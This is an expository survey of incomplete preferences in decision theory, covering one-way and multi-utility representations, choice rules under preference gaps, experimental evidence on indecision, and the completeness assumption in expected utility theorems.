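If the options are countable, every completion has a utility function, and that function is a one-way utility function for the original ranking. With uncountably many options, a ranking may have a completion but no one-way utility function. The simplest example is the wine drinker, who compares bundles by wine first and considers bread only when the amounts of wine are equal. This ranking is already complete, so a one-way utility function for it would be an ordinary utility function, and no such function exists for this ranking.

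Welfare economics offers a less contrived example. Suppose we want to compare possible futures, each an infinite sequence of generations whose welfare lies between 0 and 1. We require that one future be strictly better than another if some generation is better off in it and none is worse off, and that swapping the welfare levels of two generations make no difference. These requirements leave many pairs of futures unranked. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both requirements, but Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical function does. Gorno and Monteiro show that such a function would be exactly a one-way utility function for the incomplete ranking.

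For transitive rankings, they trace a general test to a 1989 result by Herden. A one-way function exists if and only if there is a list of sets B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on with two properties:

- Each set contains everything that is weakly preferred to any of its members.
- Whenever x ≻ y, at least one set contains x but not y.

Given such a list, we can score an option by adding 1/2 if it belongs to B₁, 1/4 if it belongs to B₂, 1/8 if it belongs to B₃, and so on. If x ≽ y, then x belongs to every set that y belongs to, so it scores at least as high. If x ≻ y, then x also belongs to at least one set that y doesn't, so it scores higher. Conversely, given a one-way function, we can form a suitable list by taking, for each rational number q, the set of options that score above q. Gorno and Monteiro extend the theory to intransitive rankings, which must also satisfy Suzumura's condition.

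### Several functions that must agree

A multi-utility representation uses a set of functions to represent a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. In this representation, x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. If one function gives x a higher number and another gives y a higher number, the agent does not rank x against y.

Evren and Ok (2011) developed the theory of multi-utility representations for options without risk in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*. Every preorder has such a representation, consisting of one function u_z for each option z, where u_z(x) is 1 if x ≽ z and 0 otherwise.

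- If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x ≽ z whenever y ≽ z, so u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z.
- If u_z(x) ≥ u_z(y) for every z, we can take z to be y. Since y is at least as good as itself, u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1, which means that x ≽ y.

For the pizza agent, this recipe gives four functions.

| Function | Cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u_cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u_pepperoni | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
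| u_mushroom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| u_both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third functions, which record whether a slice has pepperoni and whether it has mushroom, are enough by themselves. The only pair they order in opposite ways is the one the agent does not rank.

Neither of these functions is a one-way utility function. The pepperoni function gives cheese and mushroom the same score, although the agent strictly prefers mushroom. Someone who maximised it on a menu of cheese and mushroom might therefore pick cheese, which is not a maximal option. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identifies this as a practical weakness of such representations, because economists want to find an agent's possible choices by maximising one function at a time.

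*Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* (Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon, 2015) shows how to repair it. If a preorder has a one-way utility function f, each function v in the representation can be replaced by the functions v + αf, one for every positive rational number α. Adding αf breaks the unwanted ties in favour of the preferred option. Unranked pairs stay unranked, because a small enough α cannot reverse a strict difference in v. For the pizza agent, let f count the toppings and let α be 1. The pepperoni function then becomes 0 for cheese, 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for both. The mushroom function becomes the same, but with the values for mushroom and pepperoni swapped. Together they represent the agent's preferences, and each is a one-way utility function.

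Representing a ranking with continuous one-way functions can require infinitely many of them. Suppose an agent weakly prefers one bundle of wine and bread to another exactly when it contains at least as much of each. The amount of wine and the amount of bread are two continuous functions that together represent this ranking, but neither is one-way. No finite set of continuous one-way functions can represent it. Every function in such a set would have to score one litre and two loaves strictly above one litre and one loaf. By continuity, each would still do so after we removed a tiny amount of wine from the first bundle, and because the set is finite, some amount would be small enough for all of them. Every function would then score the first bundle higher, although the agent does not rank the two. Alcantud and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

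### Order dimension

The order dimension of a partial order is the smallest number of complete rankings without ties that together agree on exactly the comparisons in the partial order. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the idea in 1941. The pizza agent's ranking has dimension two. The rankings given by f and g disagree only on pepperoni and mushroom, the pair the agent leaves unranked, and one complete ranking would not be enough because it would rank that pair too.

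With a third topping, say olives, there are eight possible slices. Suppose the agent strictly prefers one slice to another exactly when it has all the other's toppings and at least one more. Three functions, one for each topping, can represent this ranking, but no two functions can.

The agent does not rank the slice that has only pepperoni against the slice that has mushroom and olives, so some function must score the pepperoni slice strictly higher. That function also scores pepperoni above mushroom alone, which scores no higher than mushroom with olives. By the same reasoning, some function must score mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and hence above pepperoni alone. One function cannot do both. The olive slice likewise needs its own function, so the dimension is three. With n toppings, the same argument gives dimension n.

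A ranking with many gaps can have a low dimension. If an agent has a thousand possible holiday destinations and ranks none of them against any other, alphabetical order and its reverse are enough to represent the ranking, because they disagree about every pair. Dimension measures how complicated the pattern of gaps is, and this pattern is as simple as possible. Fast methods exist for checking whether two orders are enough for a given ranking, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that the same question about three or more is NP-complete, so no known method quickly finds the dimension of every large ranking.

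On a countable set, the order dimension equals the smallest number of functions in a multi-utility representation. Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2022), in *On a geometrical notion of dimension for partially ordered sets*, use the wine drinker's ranking to show that the two numbers can differ widely on an uncountable set. The ranking is complete, so its order dimension is one, but any multi-utility representation needs uncountably many functions. If countably many were enough, we could rescale each to lie between 0 and 1 and add half of the first, a quarter of the second and so on. The sum would be a utility function for the ranking, which is impossible because the ranking has no utility function.

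### When a gap can pass for a tie

It would be simpler to treat every unranked pair as a case of indifference and go back to a single utility function. This works for the four slices, because the function h gives pepperoni and mushroom the same number, keeps every strict preference and adds no others.

Treating gaps as ties fails when we add a penny to one of the options. Suppose the agent has a gap between pepperoni and mushroom, and another between pepperoni and mushroom plus a penny. As with the egg and the album, the gaps cannot both be ties, because mushroom would then tie with mushroom plus a penny, and the agent strictly prefers to have the penny.

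An agent may strictly prefer B to A but not rank C against either of them. The AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell call this pattern "strong incompleteness" in *Why Not Subagents?*. In a transitive ranking of finitely many options, we can treat unranked pairs as indifference if and only if this pattern never occurs.

We have already seen why the pattern prevents a representation. To show that it is the only obstacle, suppose a transitive ranking does not contain it, and put two options in the same group whenever the agent strictly prefers neither. If C belongs with both A and B, then A and B belong together. Otherwise the agent would strictly prefer one of them, say B, to the other. C could not be tied with either, because transitivity would then give a strict preference between C and the other option. So C would have a gap with both, which is the forbidden pattern.

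The groups are also ordered. Suppose the agent strictly prefers B to A, and C is in B's group. C cannot be in A's group, because A and B would then be in the same group. Nor can the agent strictly prefer A to C, because it would then strictly prefer B to C, and they are in the same group. So it strictly prefers C to A. The same reasoning applies to the members of A's group, so everything in B's group ranks above everything in A's. Numbering the groups from the bottom up gives the utility function.

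Few rankings with gaps pass this test once there are more than a handful of options. Of the 19 possible partial orders of three options, 13 allow every gap to be read as a tie. With four options, only 75 of 219 do. If a gap remains after even one sweetening or souring, it can't be read as a tie once the ranking includes the altered option. Gustafsson requires every gap to remain after some souring, so on his definition no gap can be read as a tie when all the relevant options are included.

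Strong incompleteness can also prevent any single function from identifying the maximal options on every menu. Gorno and Monteiro consider an agent that strictly prefers a to c and ranks b against neither. Both options are maximal on the menu {a, b}, so a function whose highest-scoring options are exactly the maximal ones must give a and b the same number. It must also give b and c the same number, because both are maximal on {b, c}. That makes a and c equal, although a is the only maximal option on {a, c}. Gorno and Monteiro prove, however, that if a preorder has a one-way function, then for any one menu it has a one-way function whose highest-scoring options are exactly the maximal ones.

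### What the functions stand for

The representations differ in what they keep and in what we can do with one function or ranking taken alone.

| Representation | Does it keep the gaps? | Is its top choice always maximal? | Which rankings have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way utility function | no | yes | countable ones that satisfy Suzumura's condition, and some uncountable ones |
| Completion | no | yes | all that satisfy Suzumura's condition |
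| Multi-utility representation | yes | not if we maximise only one of its functions | all preorders |
| Multi-utility representation made of one-way functions | yes | yes, for each function | all preorders with a one-way function |

All four representations keep the agent's strict preferences, but only the last two let us recover a preorder in full. They do this by using more than one function, so it is tempting to imagine that each function belongs to a separate agent.

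Sometimes each function belongs to a person. If we rank policies by whether every citizen finds one at least as good as another, the functions can be the citizens' own utility functions, because we built the ranking from them. A committee that trades only by unanimous consent can be described in the same way. But the functions need not belong to anybody. In the pizza example they record toppings, and for someone comparing holidays they might record comfort, weather and food.

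Evren, writing about choices between gambles, interprets the functions in two ways. If every function is one-way, each describes a way the agent might actually choose, so we can think of it as one of the agent's possible selves. If some are not one-way, the agent behaves more like a coalition of people who accept a change when it makes at least one of them better off and none worse off. These are analogies. A possible self is a pattern of choice that the agent's preferences permit, and describing it does not show that anything inside the agent follows it.

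We cannot infer from the ranking how many inner agents to look for. The agent with a thousand unranked destinations can be represented by two functions, alphabetical order and its reverse. The three-line proof gives another representation with a thousand functions, each of which scores one destination 1 and all the others 0. Choosing the smallest representation doesn't identify the inner agents either, because other pairs of functions also work, such as the order by distance from home, with ties broken alphabetically, and its reverse. The agent may simply never have compared the destinations, and may have no parties inside it that favour different places.

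## How an agent can choose between options it does not rank

Suppose someone can have a safari with $50 of spending money (A), the same safari without the money (A−), or a scuba diving trip (B). She strictly prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the safaris. Her preferences rule out A−, because she could have the same holiday and the money as well. They don't determine whether she should choose A or B, so she has to choose between those two on some other basis.

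### Permissible, mandatory and actual choices

Richard Bradley distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those the agent actually makes. Here A and B are both permissible and neither is mandatory. If she goes diving, her preferences explain why she didn't take the safari without the money, but they can't explain why she didn't take the safari with it. That explanation must come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the travel agent described the trips or what her friends usually do.

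To work out which choices are permissible, we need a rule that connects the ranking to the menu. Bradley compares three.

- Optimality permits an option if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu.
- Maximality permits an option if nothing else on the menu is strictly preferred to it.
- Strong maximality permits an option if nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it or to any option linked to it by a chain of indifferences within the menu.

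Optimality permits none of the three holidays. The safari with the money (A) is not at least as good as the diving trip (B), B is not at least as good as either safari, and the other safari (A−) is worse than A. Maximality permits A and B. Strong maximality also permits both, because no two of these holidays are tied.

Economists usually define rational choice as optimality. This works when preferences are complete, because optimality then permits the same options as maximality, but it is too strict when some options are unranked. If someone had to choose between two holidays they couldn't compare, optimality would forbid both, and being unable to compare them is hardly a reason to rule out both.

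Maximality has critics too. In *Pick the sugar*, the source of the holiday example, the philosopher Seamus Bradley denies that an option is always permissible just because nothing is strictly preferred to it. He argues that a series of choices, each permissible under maximality, can leave the traveller without the $50.

### When two options are tied

Maximality and strong maximality can disagree when the agent is indifferent between two options on the menu. The teacher described earlier ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol equally, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Suppose she has to nominate one of them for a prize.

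| Rule | Permissible from {A, A−, B} | Permissible from {Ann, Bob, Carol} |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | nothing | nobody |
| Maximality | A or B | Ann or Carol |
| Strong maximality | A or B | Ann |

Maximality permits Carol because the teacher doesn't strictly prefer anyone else to her. Under strong maximality, the teacher first crosses out Bob, because she prefers Ann to him, and then crosses out Carol, because Carol is tied with Bob. Richard Bradley defends this by arguing that if an agent regards two options as equally good, then whenever both are available, either both should be permissible or neither should. Maximality violates that principle here by permitting Carol and forbidding Bob.

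Strong maximality has its own drawback. The teacher may nominate Carol when the only alternative is Ann or when it is Bob, but not when both are available. Bob's presence therefore rules Carol out, even though the teacher would never nominate Bob with Ann available. Bradley anticipates the objection that his rule reintroduces the transitivity of indifference, and he replies that an agent can follow it by crossing out options one step at a time. That shows the rule is easy to follow, but the teacher still has to reject Carol in favour of Ann, whom she does not rank above Carol.

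The two rules agree whenever weak preference is transitive. If an agent strictly prefers z to y, and a chain of indifferences links y to x, then by transitivity the agent also strictly prefers z to x, so maximality already forbids x. The dispute therefore matters only to someone who, like Bradley, thinks a rational agent's preferences can be intransitive where they are incomplete.

The rules also differ in how consistent preferences must be for every finite menu to have a permissible option. Bradley shows that maximality requires acyclicity, strong maximality requires Suzumura's condition, and optimality requires both completeness and acyclicity. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of 600 grains of sugar or less has preferences that violate Suzumura's condition. If she is offered all thousand cups, maximality permits any cup with at most 600 grains. Strong maximality permits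 none, because a chain of ties links every cup to the last one, and she strictly prefers the first cup to the last. Bradley would blame her preferences, but one could also blame the rule, since she would be happy to drink many of the cups.

### Ways to settle an unranked pair

Suppose that weak preference is transitive and that only the safari with the money and the diving trip are left. Maximality permits either, so the traveller needs another way to decide.

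A traveller who does not rank a diving trip against a safari can pick one arbitrarily. If she picks afresh each time, she may go diving this year and on safari next year, and she will look inconsistent even though she has never acted against a preference. She could instead adopt a completion of her preferences, which is a full ranking that keeps the preferences she has and fills in the missing ones, and take whatever it ranks highest. Seamus Bradley attributes a proposal of this kind to the philosopher Sarah Moss, who describes the decision as identifying with one of the admissible completions. If the traveller keeps to the same completion, her choices will not reveal that her preferences are incomplete, and the same is true if she has a fixed policy of choosing diving over safari.

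She can also randomise, for example by tossing a coin between A and B. A coin toss is a new option, and we can't tell from a ranking of holidays how good it is. If she likes leaving things to chance, she may strictly prefer the toss to either holiday, and tossing the coin would then express a preference rather than the lack of one.

An agent who does not rank her options can also defer the choice. In a well-known story, the economist Thomas Schelling went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. In one model of deferral, the agent chooses an option only if it is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise chooses nothing. The apparent defect of this rule, that it sometimes selects no option, becomes a prediction that the agent will defer.

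*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) shows why treating "choose nothing" as one more option on every menu can mislead. In its example, Eve prefers w to x and to y but cannot compare w with z. She takes w from {w, x, y} and chooses nothing from {w, z}. If "nothing" is an option, she has chosen w over nothing and then nothing over w, which violates the weak axiom. Yet she has followed her preferences faithfully, and she did not defer because she judged that having nothing was better than having w.

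Finally, she can keep what she holds unless she is offered something she strictly prefers. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this rule for people with incomplete preferences. If the traveller already has a ticket for the safari without the money, she will swap it for A but not for B. If she has a ticket for the diving trip, she will keep it. Her final choice therefore depends on which ticket she started with, even though her preferences and options are the same in both cases.

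Keeping what one holds is easy to confuse with deferring. Someone with no insurance who cannot decide between two policies, and so buys neither, is deferring. Someone who has one of the policies and cannot decide whether to switch keeps what she holds and remains insured. Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model*, shows that a single incomplete ranking can produce both behaviours, so we need not assume that a person's preferences change when she acquires something.

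None of these methods follows from the ranking. The ranking of A and B records only that neither is weakly preferred to the other, so it is unchanged if we swap their names. A rule based only on this ranking must therefore permit both or forbid both. The ranking also contains no information about coins, whether waiting is possible or which ticket the traveller holds. Two people with the same preferences could choose between A and B in different ways without either making a mistake.

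Adding a third option can settle the choice between two options that the agent does not rank. Gerasimou's 2012 model permits only maximal options that are also strictly preferred to at least one other option on the menu. From {A, A−, B} it permits only A, because A is strictly preferred to A− and B is not strictly preferred to anything. This fits what psychologists call the attraction effect, first reported in 1982, in which adding an inferior version of an option makes people more likely to choose the original. The rule may describe people well, but it is hard to defend as advice. If a travel agent replaced the worse safari on the list with a slightly worse diving trip, a traveller following the rule would have to go diving instead of on safari, although she would not want either of the inferior trips.

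### Telling indecision from indifference

An agent that may choose any maximal option can violate Sen's condition beta, as in the example of the egg and the album. Its choices do satisfy alpha and expansion, also called gamma. Expansion requires that if an agent may choose x from each of two menus, it may also choose x from the menu that combines them. In 1976 Thomas Schwartz showed that if an agent chooses at least one option from every menu in a finite set of options, its choices satisfy alpha and expansion if and only if a single acyclic strict preference makes the permissible options on each menu exactly the maximal ones.

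Maximal choice satisfies the two conditions, as is easy to check. For the converse, let x ≻ y mean that the agent may choose only x from {x, y}.

- If the agent may choose x from a menu, then by alpha it may choose x from every pair on that menu that includes x. So nothing there is strictly preferred to x.
- If nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to x, the agent may choose x from each of those pairs. By expansion, it may choose x from the whole menu.
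- If there were a cycle of strict preferences, the menu made up of its members would have no maximal option, and the agent would choose nothing from it.

The theorem recovers only strict preferences, so when the agent may choose either of two options, we can't use it to determine whether they are tied or unranked. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, address this problem by relaxing the weak axiom.

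- The weak axiom requires y to be permissible if, for some permissible option x, the agent may choose y from a menu that contains x.
- Eliaz and Ok require y to be permissible only if this is true for every permissible option x.

The traveller may choose A or B from {A, A−, B}. She may choose A− when B is available, so the weak axiom requires her to accept A− from this menu too. The weaker axiom doesn't require this, because she never accepts A− when A is available. If an agent chooses something from every finite menu, its permissible choices satisfy the weaker axiom exactly when they are the maximal options of some preorder.

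We can tell a tie from a gap by adding other options to the menu. If two options are tied, every menu that contains both should permit both or neither. A− and B fail this test, because adding A makes A− impermissible but not B. This applies the reasoning of the sweetening test to permissible choices.

The method works only with a rich enough set of options. Richard Bradley warns that an unranked pair will look tied if no third option is preferred to one member and not to the other. The agent with a thousand holiday destinations and no preferences among them may choose any destination from any menu, so the method would count them all as equally good. Eliaz and Ok's theory treats a pair as unranked only when some third option reveals that it is. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this restriction doesn't reduce the range of choices the theory can explain.

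The test can also make the opposite mistake, indicating a gap between two cups that the coffee drinker regards as tied. This can happen because the test, like the sweetening test, relies on the assumption that indifference is transitive.

These conditions are also difficult to apply in practice because they concern what an agent may choose, and we usually see only what people did choose, as in shopping records. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment that allowed subjects to select several options from a menu. Some subjects had to choose, while others could decline. The models considered in the paper explained the choices of nearly 60% of subjects well.

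### Experiments that look for gaps

Most experiments on gaps offer people a way to avoid choosing and then try to work out why they took it. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let subjects commit immediately to a lottery or to a sum of cash, or keep both options open and choose a week later. Committing earned a small bonus. Someone indifferent between the lottery and the cash should commit, because either one with the bonus is better than either without it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore counted subjects who preferred to wait as having a gap, and concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

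Someone with complete preferences might also wait because she expected to learn something during the week or because she liked having options. Inferring incomplete preferences from waiting depends on the assumption that an indecisive person strictly prefers to postpone, which Danan (2005) had stated explicitly in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*. The theoretical paper *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* studies agents who follow the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open". It finds that even the slightest indecisiveness gives such an agent a preference for flexibility. Liking to have options is therefore an alternative explanation for waiting, but it can also result from incomplete preferences.

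In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let subjects hand the decision to a random device. Subjects compared a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition with lotteries that had the same prizes and known odds. If a subject is indifferent between the bet and a lottery with a 40% chance of winning, she should strictly prefer a lottery with a 45% chance to the bet. Indifference can therefore explain why a subject uses the device once, but not why she uses it at several different odds. About half of the subjects used it more than once.

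Some people might use the device because they like to hedge against the unknown urn, so a later experiment charged a small fee for it. Among the subjects who used the device repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl took refusal as a sign of incomplete preferences and payment as a sign of a taste for randomising. But subjects who liked randomising and valued it at less than the fee would also have refused, so some of those who never paid may have had complete preferences.

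*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used real goods. Students at the University of St Andrews were offered all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. Some students had to choose from each menu. Others could defer the choice, but then had to choose later and might lose £1 (50p in a second experiment) from an endowment of £7 or £8. The analysis covered 282 students across the two experiments.

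Of the students who could defer, 35% did so at least once, on an average of about 12 menus each. The students who could defer also chose more consistently, with 71% never violating the weak axiom, compared with 57% of those who had to choose. For about four-fifths of the students who deferred, utility maximisation fitted less well than a model of incomplete preferences in which a person chooses only a best option and otherwise defers.

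We would expect this result if forcing people to choose between options they don't rank made them contradict themselves, but the evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. People who defer make fewer choices that can conflict. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test, the difference shrank from 14 percentage points to about 4. They found no significant overall difference in consistency in a further experiment with lotteries. In the first headset experiment, they also excluded 58 students who had deferred on at least one menu containing a single headset. Those menus offered no other headset to compare, so people must sometimes defer for reasons other than being unable to rank the headsets.

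Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people to compare pairs of gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, subjects could rank one gamble higher, rank both the same or say that they didn't know. To give subjects a reason to answer carefully, the researchers used their answers to estimate what they would choose in another comparison and paid them based on that estimate. The estimate left out the pairs that subjects said they couldn't rank.

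Thirty-nine percent of subjects answered "don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Subjects seemed to distinguish them from ties. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% reported a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to report ties when two gambles had similar payoffs and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart.

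Nielsen and Rigotti concluded that most of the gaps came from people's tastes, in this case their attitudes to risk, rather than from uncertainty about the chance of a verb. Among subjects who were certain of that chance, 36% reported a gap, compared with 43% of the others. When they told new subjects the exact probability, 37% still reported one.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object that this payment scheme does not guarantee honest answers. In their own experiment, they looked for choices that no plausible complete ranking could explain. In each of 12 rounds, 218 students could bet on which of two shapes was larger, or randomise between the two bets. The students also compared each bet with lotteries whose chance of winning ran from 0 to 100%, and could name a range of chances for which they wanted a random draw to choose between the bet and the lottery.

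Suppose a student thinks the chance that the left shape is larger could be anything from 40% to 60%, and she ranks a bet above a lottery only if the bet is better at every probability in that range. She will name that range for both bets, so the two upper limits total 120%. Several standard models of people who dislike unknown odds but have complete preferences limit this total to 100%. In rounds where students named a range, the average total was 126%.

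Students randomised between the two bets in 63% of rounds. Halevy and colleagues could explain 32% of these cases by indifference and another 38% by a much broader class of complete preferences that allow for hedging. They attribute the remaining 30% to incomplete preferences. They regard this as a lower bound, since behaviour that fits a complete ranking may still come from an incomplete one. This 30% also includes any mistakes that fit none of the models, and the share falls to 26% among the 114 students who passed three simple checks.

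### Noise and imprecision

Noise is the main rival to incomplete preferences as an explanation for inconsistent choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that people often choose differently when they face the same risky decision again. If choices vary by accident, some of the inconsistency that looks like a missing ranking may come from people who rank every option but sometimes choose by mistake.

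Noise is a serious problem for the most striking number in this literature, Nielsen and Rigotti's estimate that 98% of subjects have incomplete preferences. They also made their subjects choose from the same pairs without the option of saying "don't know", and subjects reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported. The 98% figure counts every reversal as a gap in preferences. But each subject compared 48 pairs of different gambles, so someone with complete preferences whose two answers differed by accident only 5% of the time would still have about a 90% chance of at least one reversal.

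Nielsen and Rigotti support their interpretation by pointing out that reversals were most common on the pairs that other subjects said they could not rank, with correlations of about 0.8. Gaps in subjects' preferences would produce this pattern, but so would noise if those pairs were close in value, because a small error is then enough to change the answer.

A comparison by Halevy and colleagues is harder to explain by noise alone. One round showed two squares, and another showed two rectangles with almost the same areas. Students picked the larger shape 58% of the time with the squares and 55% with the rectangles. But they named a range for at least one bet in 32% of the square rounds and 54% of the rectangle rounds. With the squares, they more often gave both bets a chance of exactly 50%, as an indifferent person would. Having to weigh height against width in the rectangles seems to have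 made students more indecisive without making their guesses noticeably worse.

Another possibility is imprecision, meaning that people have a complete ranking but know it only roughly. The economists Robin Cubitt, Daniel Navarro-Martinez and Chris Starmer asked people to compare lotteries with a series of cash amounts and to say where they were unsure. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, 87% of subjects were unsure about at least one comparison. But each subject also had to name a single amount at which they would switch between the lottery and the cash, and they did. That amount could be their best estimate of a ranking they already had, or a completion they made up because the experimenter asked for one.

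Asking people whether they know their preference does not distinguish between these possibilities. In another experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs from 200 subjects and deliberately made some comparisons complicated. The share of subjects who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Someone could honestly give that answer even if she would rank every pair of gambles once she knew the payoffs.

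If imprecision came mainly from missing information, people should be less willing to defer when they learn nothing by deferring. In the first headset experiment, students could try out the headsets before making their final choice, and in the second they could not. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that students deferred on 3.8 menus on average in the first experiment and 4.8 in the second, which was not a significant difference. However, the second experiment also halved the cost of deferring, which may have hidden a drop in the demand for information.

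## What the expected utility theorems assume

The utility functions described so far record only the order in which an agent ranks its options, which is not enough for choosing between gambles. Suppose a traveller prefers Paris to Rome and Rome to a remote village. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 5,000, 2 and 1. She is then offered a choice between Rome and a coin toss that sends her to Paris or to the village. The coin toss averages 2 on the first scale, the same as Rome, but 2,500.5 on the second. To choose by comparing averages, she needs a scale on which the sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order.

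The expected utility of a gamble is an average of this kind. We compute it by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this formula.

### The four axioms

A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and an outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery too. We write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The first two axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are new and hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z.

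- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.
- Independence: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

If there are finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility under u is at least as high as the second's.

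Continuity rules out an outcome so terrible that the traveller would refuse to accept any chance of it, however small, in exchange for something better. Under independence, her preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on whatever they have in common. If she prefers Paris to Rome, she must also prefer a 60% chance of Paris to a 60% chance of Rome when each comes with a 40% chance of the village.

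### Building the utility function

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the same three destinations to explain the proof. We give the best outcome, Paris, a utility of 1 and the worst, the village, a utility of 0. Let G(p) be the gamble with probability p of Paris and 1 − p of the village. The utility of Rome is the p at which the traveller is indifferent between Rome and G(p).

To show that there is exactly one such p, we start with independence. Raising p replaces some chance of the village with the same chance of Paris, so by independence it makes the gamble better. If she prefers Rome to G(0.3), she also prefers it to G(0.2), and if she prefers G(0.9) to Rome, she also prefers G(0.95). As p rises from 0 to 1, her preference switches from Rome to the gamble.

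Let p* be the value of p at which she stops strictly preferring Rome to G(p). She cannot strictly prefer Rome to G(p*). If she did, then by continuity she would still prefer Rome when the chance of Paris was slightly higher, so p* would not be the point where she stopped. For the same reason, she cannot strictly prefer G(p) to Rome at the exact point where that preference starts. She therefore has no strict preference at either point or anywhere between them, which by completeness means she is indifferent. She cannot be indifferent between Rome and two different gambles, because she prefers the gamble with the higher p, so the two points coincide at p*.

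Suppose p* is 0.7, and consider a lottery with a 20% chance of Paris, a 50% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of the village. Independence lets us replace Rome with G(0.7) without making the lottery better or worse. The total chance of Paris is then 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55, which is also the lottery's expected utility. We can reduce every lottery to a chance of Paris in this way, and she prefers whichever lottery gives her the higher chance.

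The resulting scale is unique except for its zero point and unit. We could multiply 1, 0.7 and 0 by 4 and add 1, giving 5, 3.8 and 1, and every comparison of averages would stay the same. Cubing the numbers would keep their order but lower Rome to 0.343, and the coin toss between Paris and the village would wrongly rank above Rome.

Li checked a version of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not whether an agent that prefers some lotteries to others could satisfy them. Li's continuity axiom also covers cases where Y ties with X. When Y is X itself, the axiom requires some gamble between X and Z to be strictly better than X, but independence makes every such gamble worse than X. As written, Li's axioms therefore hold only for an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries. Requiring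 X ≻ Y ≻ Z, as above, removes the conflict.

### Where completeness enters

Now suppose the traveller strictly prefers Rome to G(p) when p is below 0.4, strictly prefers G(p) to Rome when p is above 0.7, and has a preferential gap between them when p is from 0.4 to 0.7. Raising the chance of Paris from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the gamble, but she still prefers neither option, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg did not create a preference between the egg and the album.

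She stops preferring Rome at 0.4 and starts preferring the gamble at 0.7, and she is not indifferent anywhere in between. The construction therefore gives Rome no utility, and picking a number would not fix this. A utility of 0.55 would rank Rome above G(0.5) and below G(0.6), but she doesn't rank it against either gamble. Any other number would also add comparisons she does not make.

Her preferences can still satisfy the other three axioms. For example, they do if she strictly prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility for every value of u(Rome) from 0.4 to 0.7, and is indifferent only between identical lotteries. So completeness does not follow from the other axioms.

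According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many people deny that rationality requires completeness, because they think rationality governs the judgements an agent holds without requiring a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that the agent could complete its preferences without violating any other requirement. The traveller meets this condition, since she could settle on any utility for Rome from 0.4 to 0.7.

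### Theorems about probability

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in a casino. Most decisions come without stated probabilities, and several other theorems are attempts to derive them.

Dutch book arguments, which go back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, derive the laws of probability from betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, somebody believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells her both collects $1.02 and pays out exactly $1, so she is sure to lose two cents. In general, a bookmaker can guarantee such a loss if and only if the bettor's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

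This argument assumes that she has a single price for each ticket, at which she would either buy or sell, and that every dollar is worth the same to her. Someone who would buy either ticket only for 40 cents or less, and sell it only for 60 cents or more, has no such price, and the bookmaker cannot profit from her in this way. The argument also doesn't constrain her other preferences. The traveller could have flawless degrees of belief and still not rank Rome against G(0.5).

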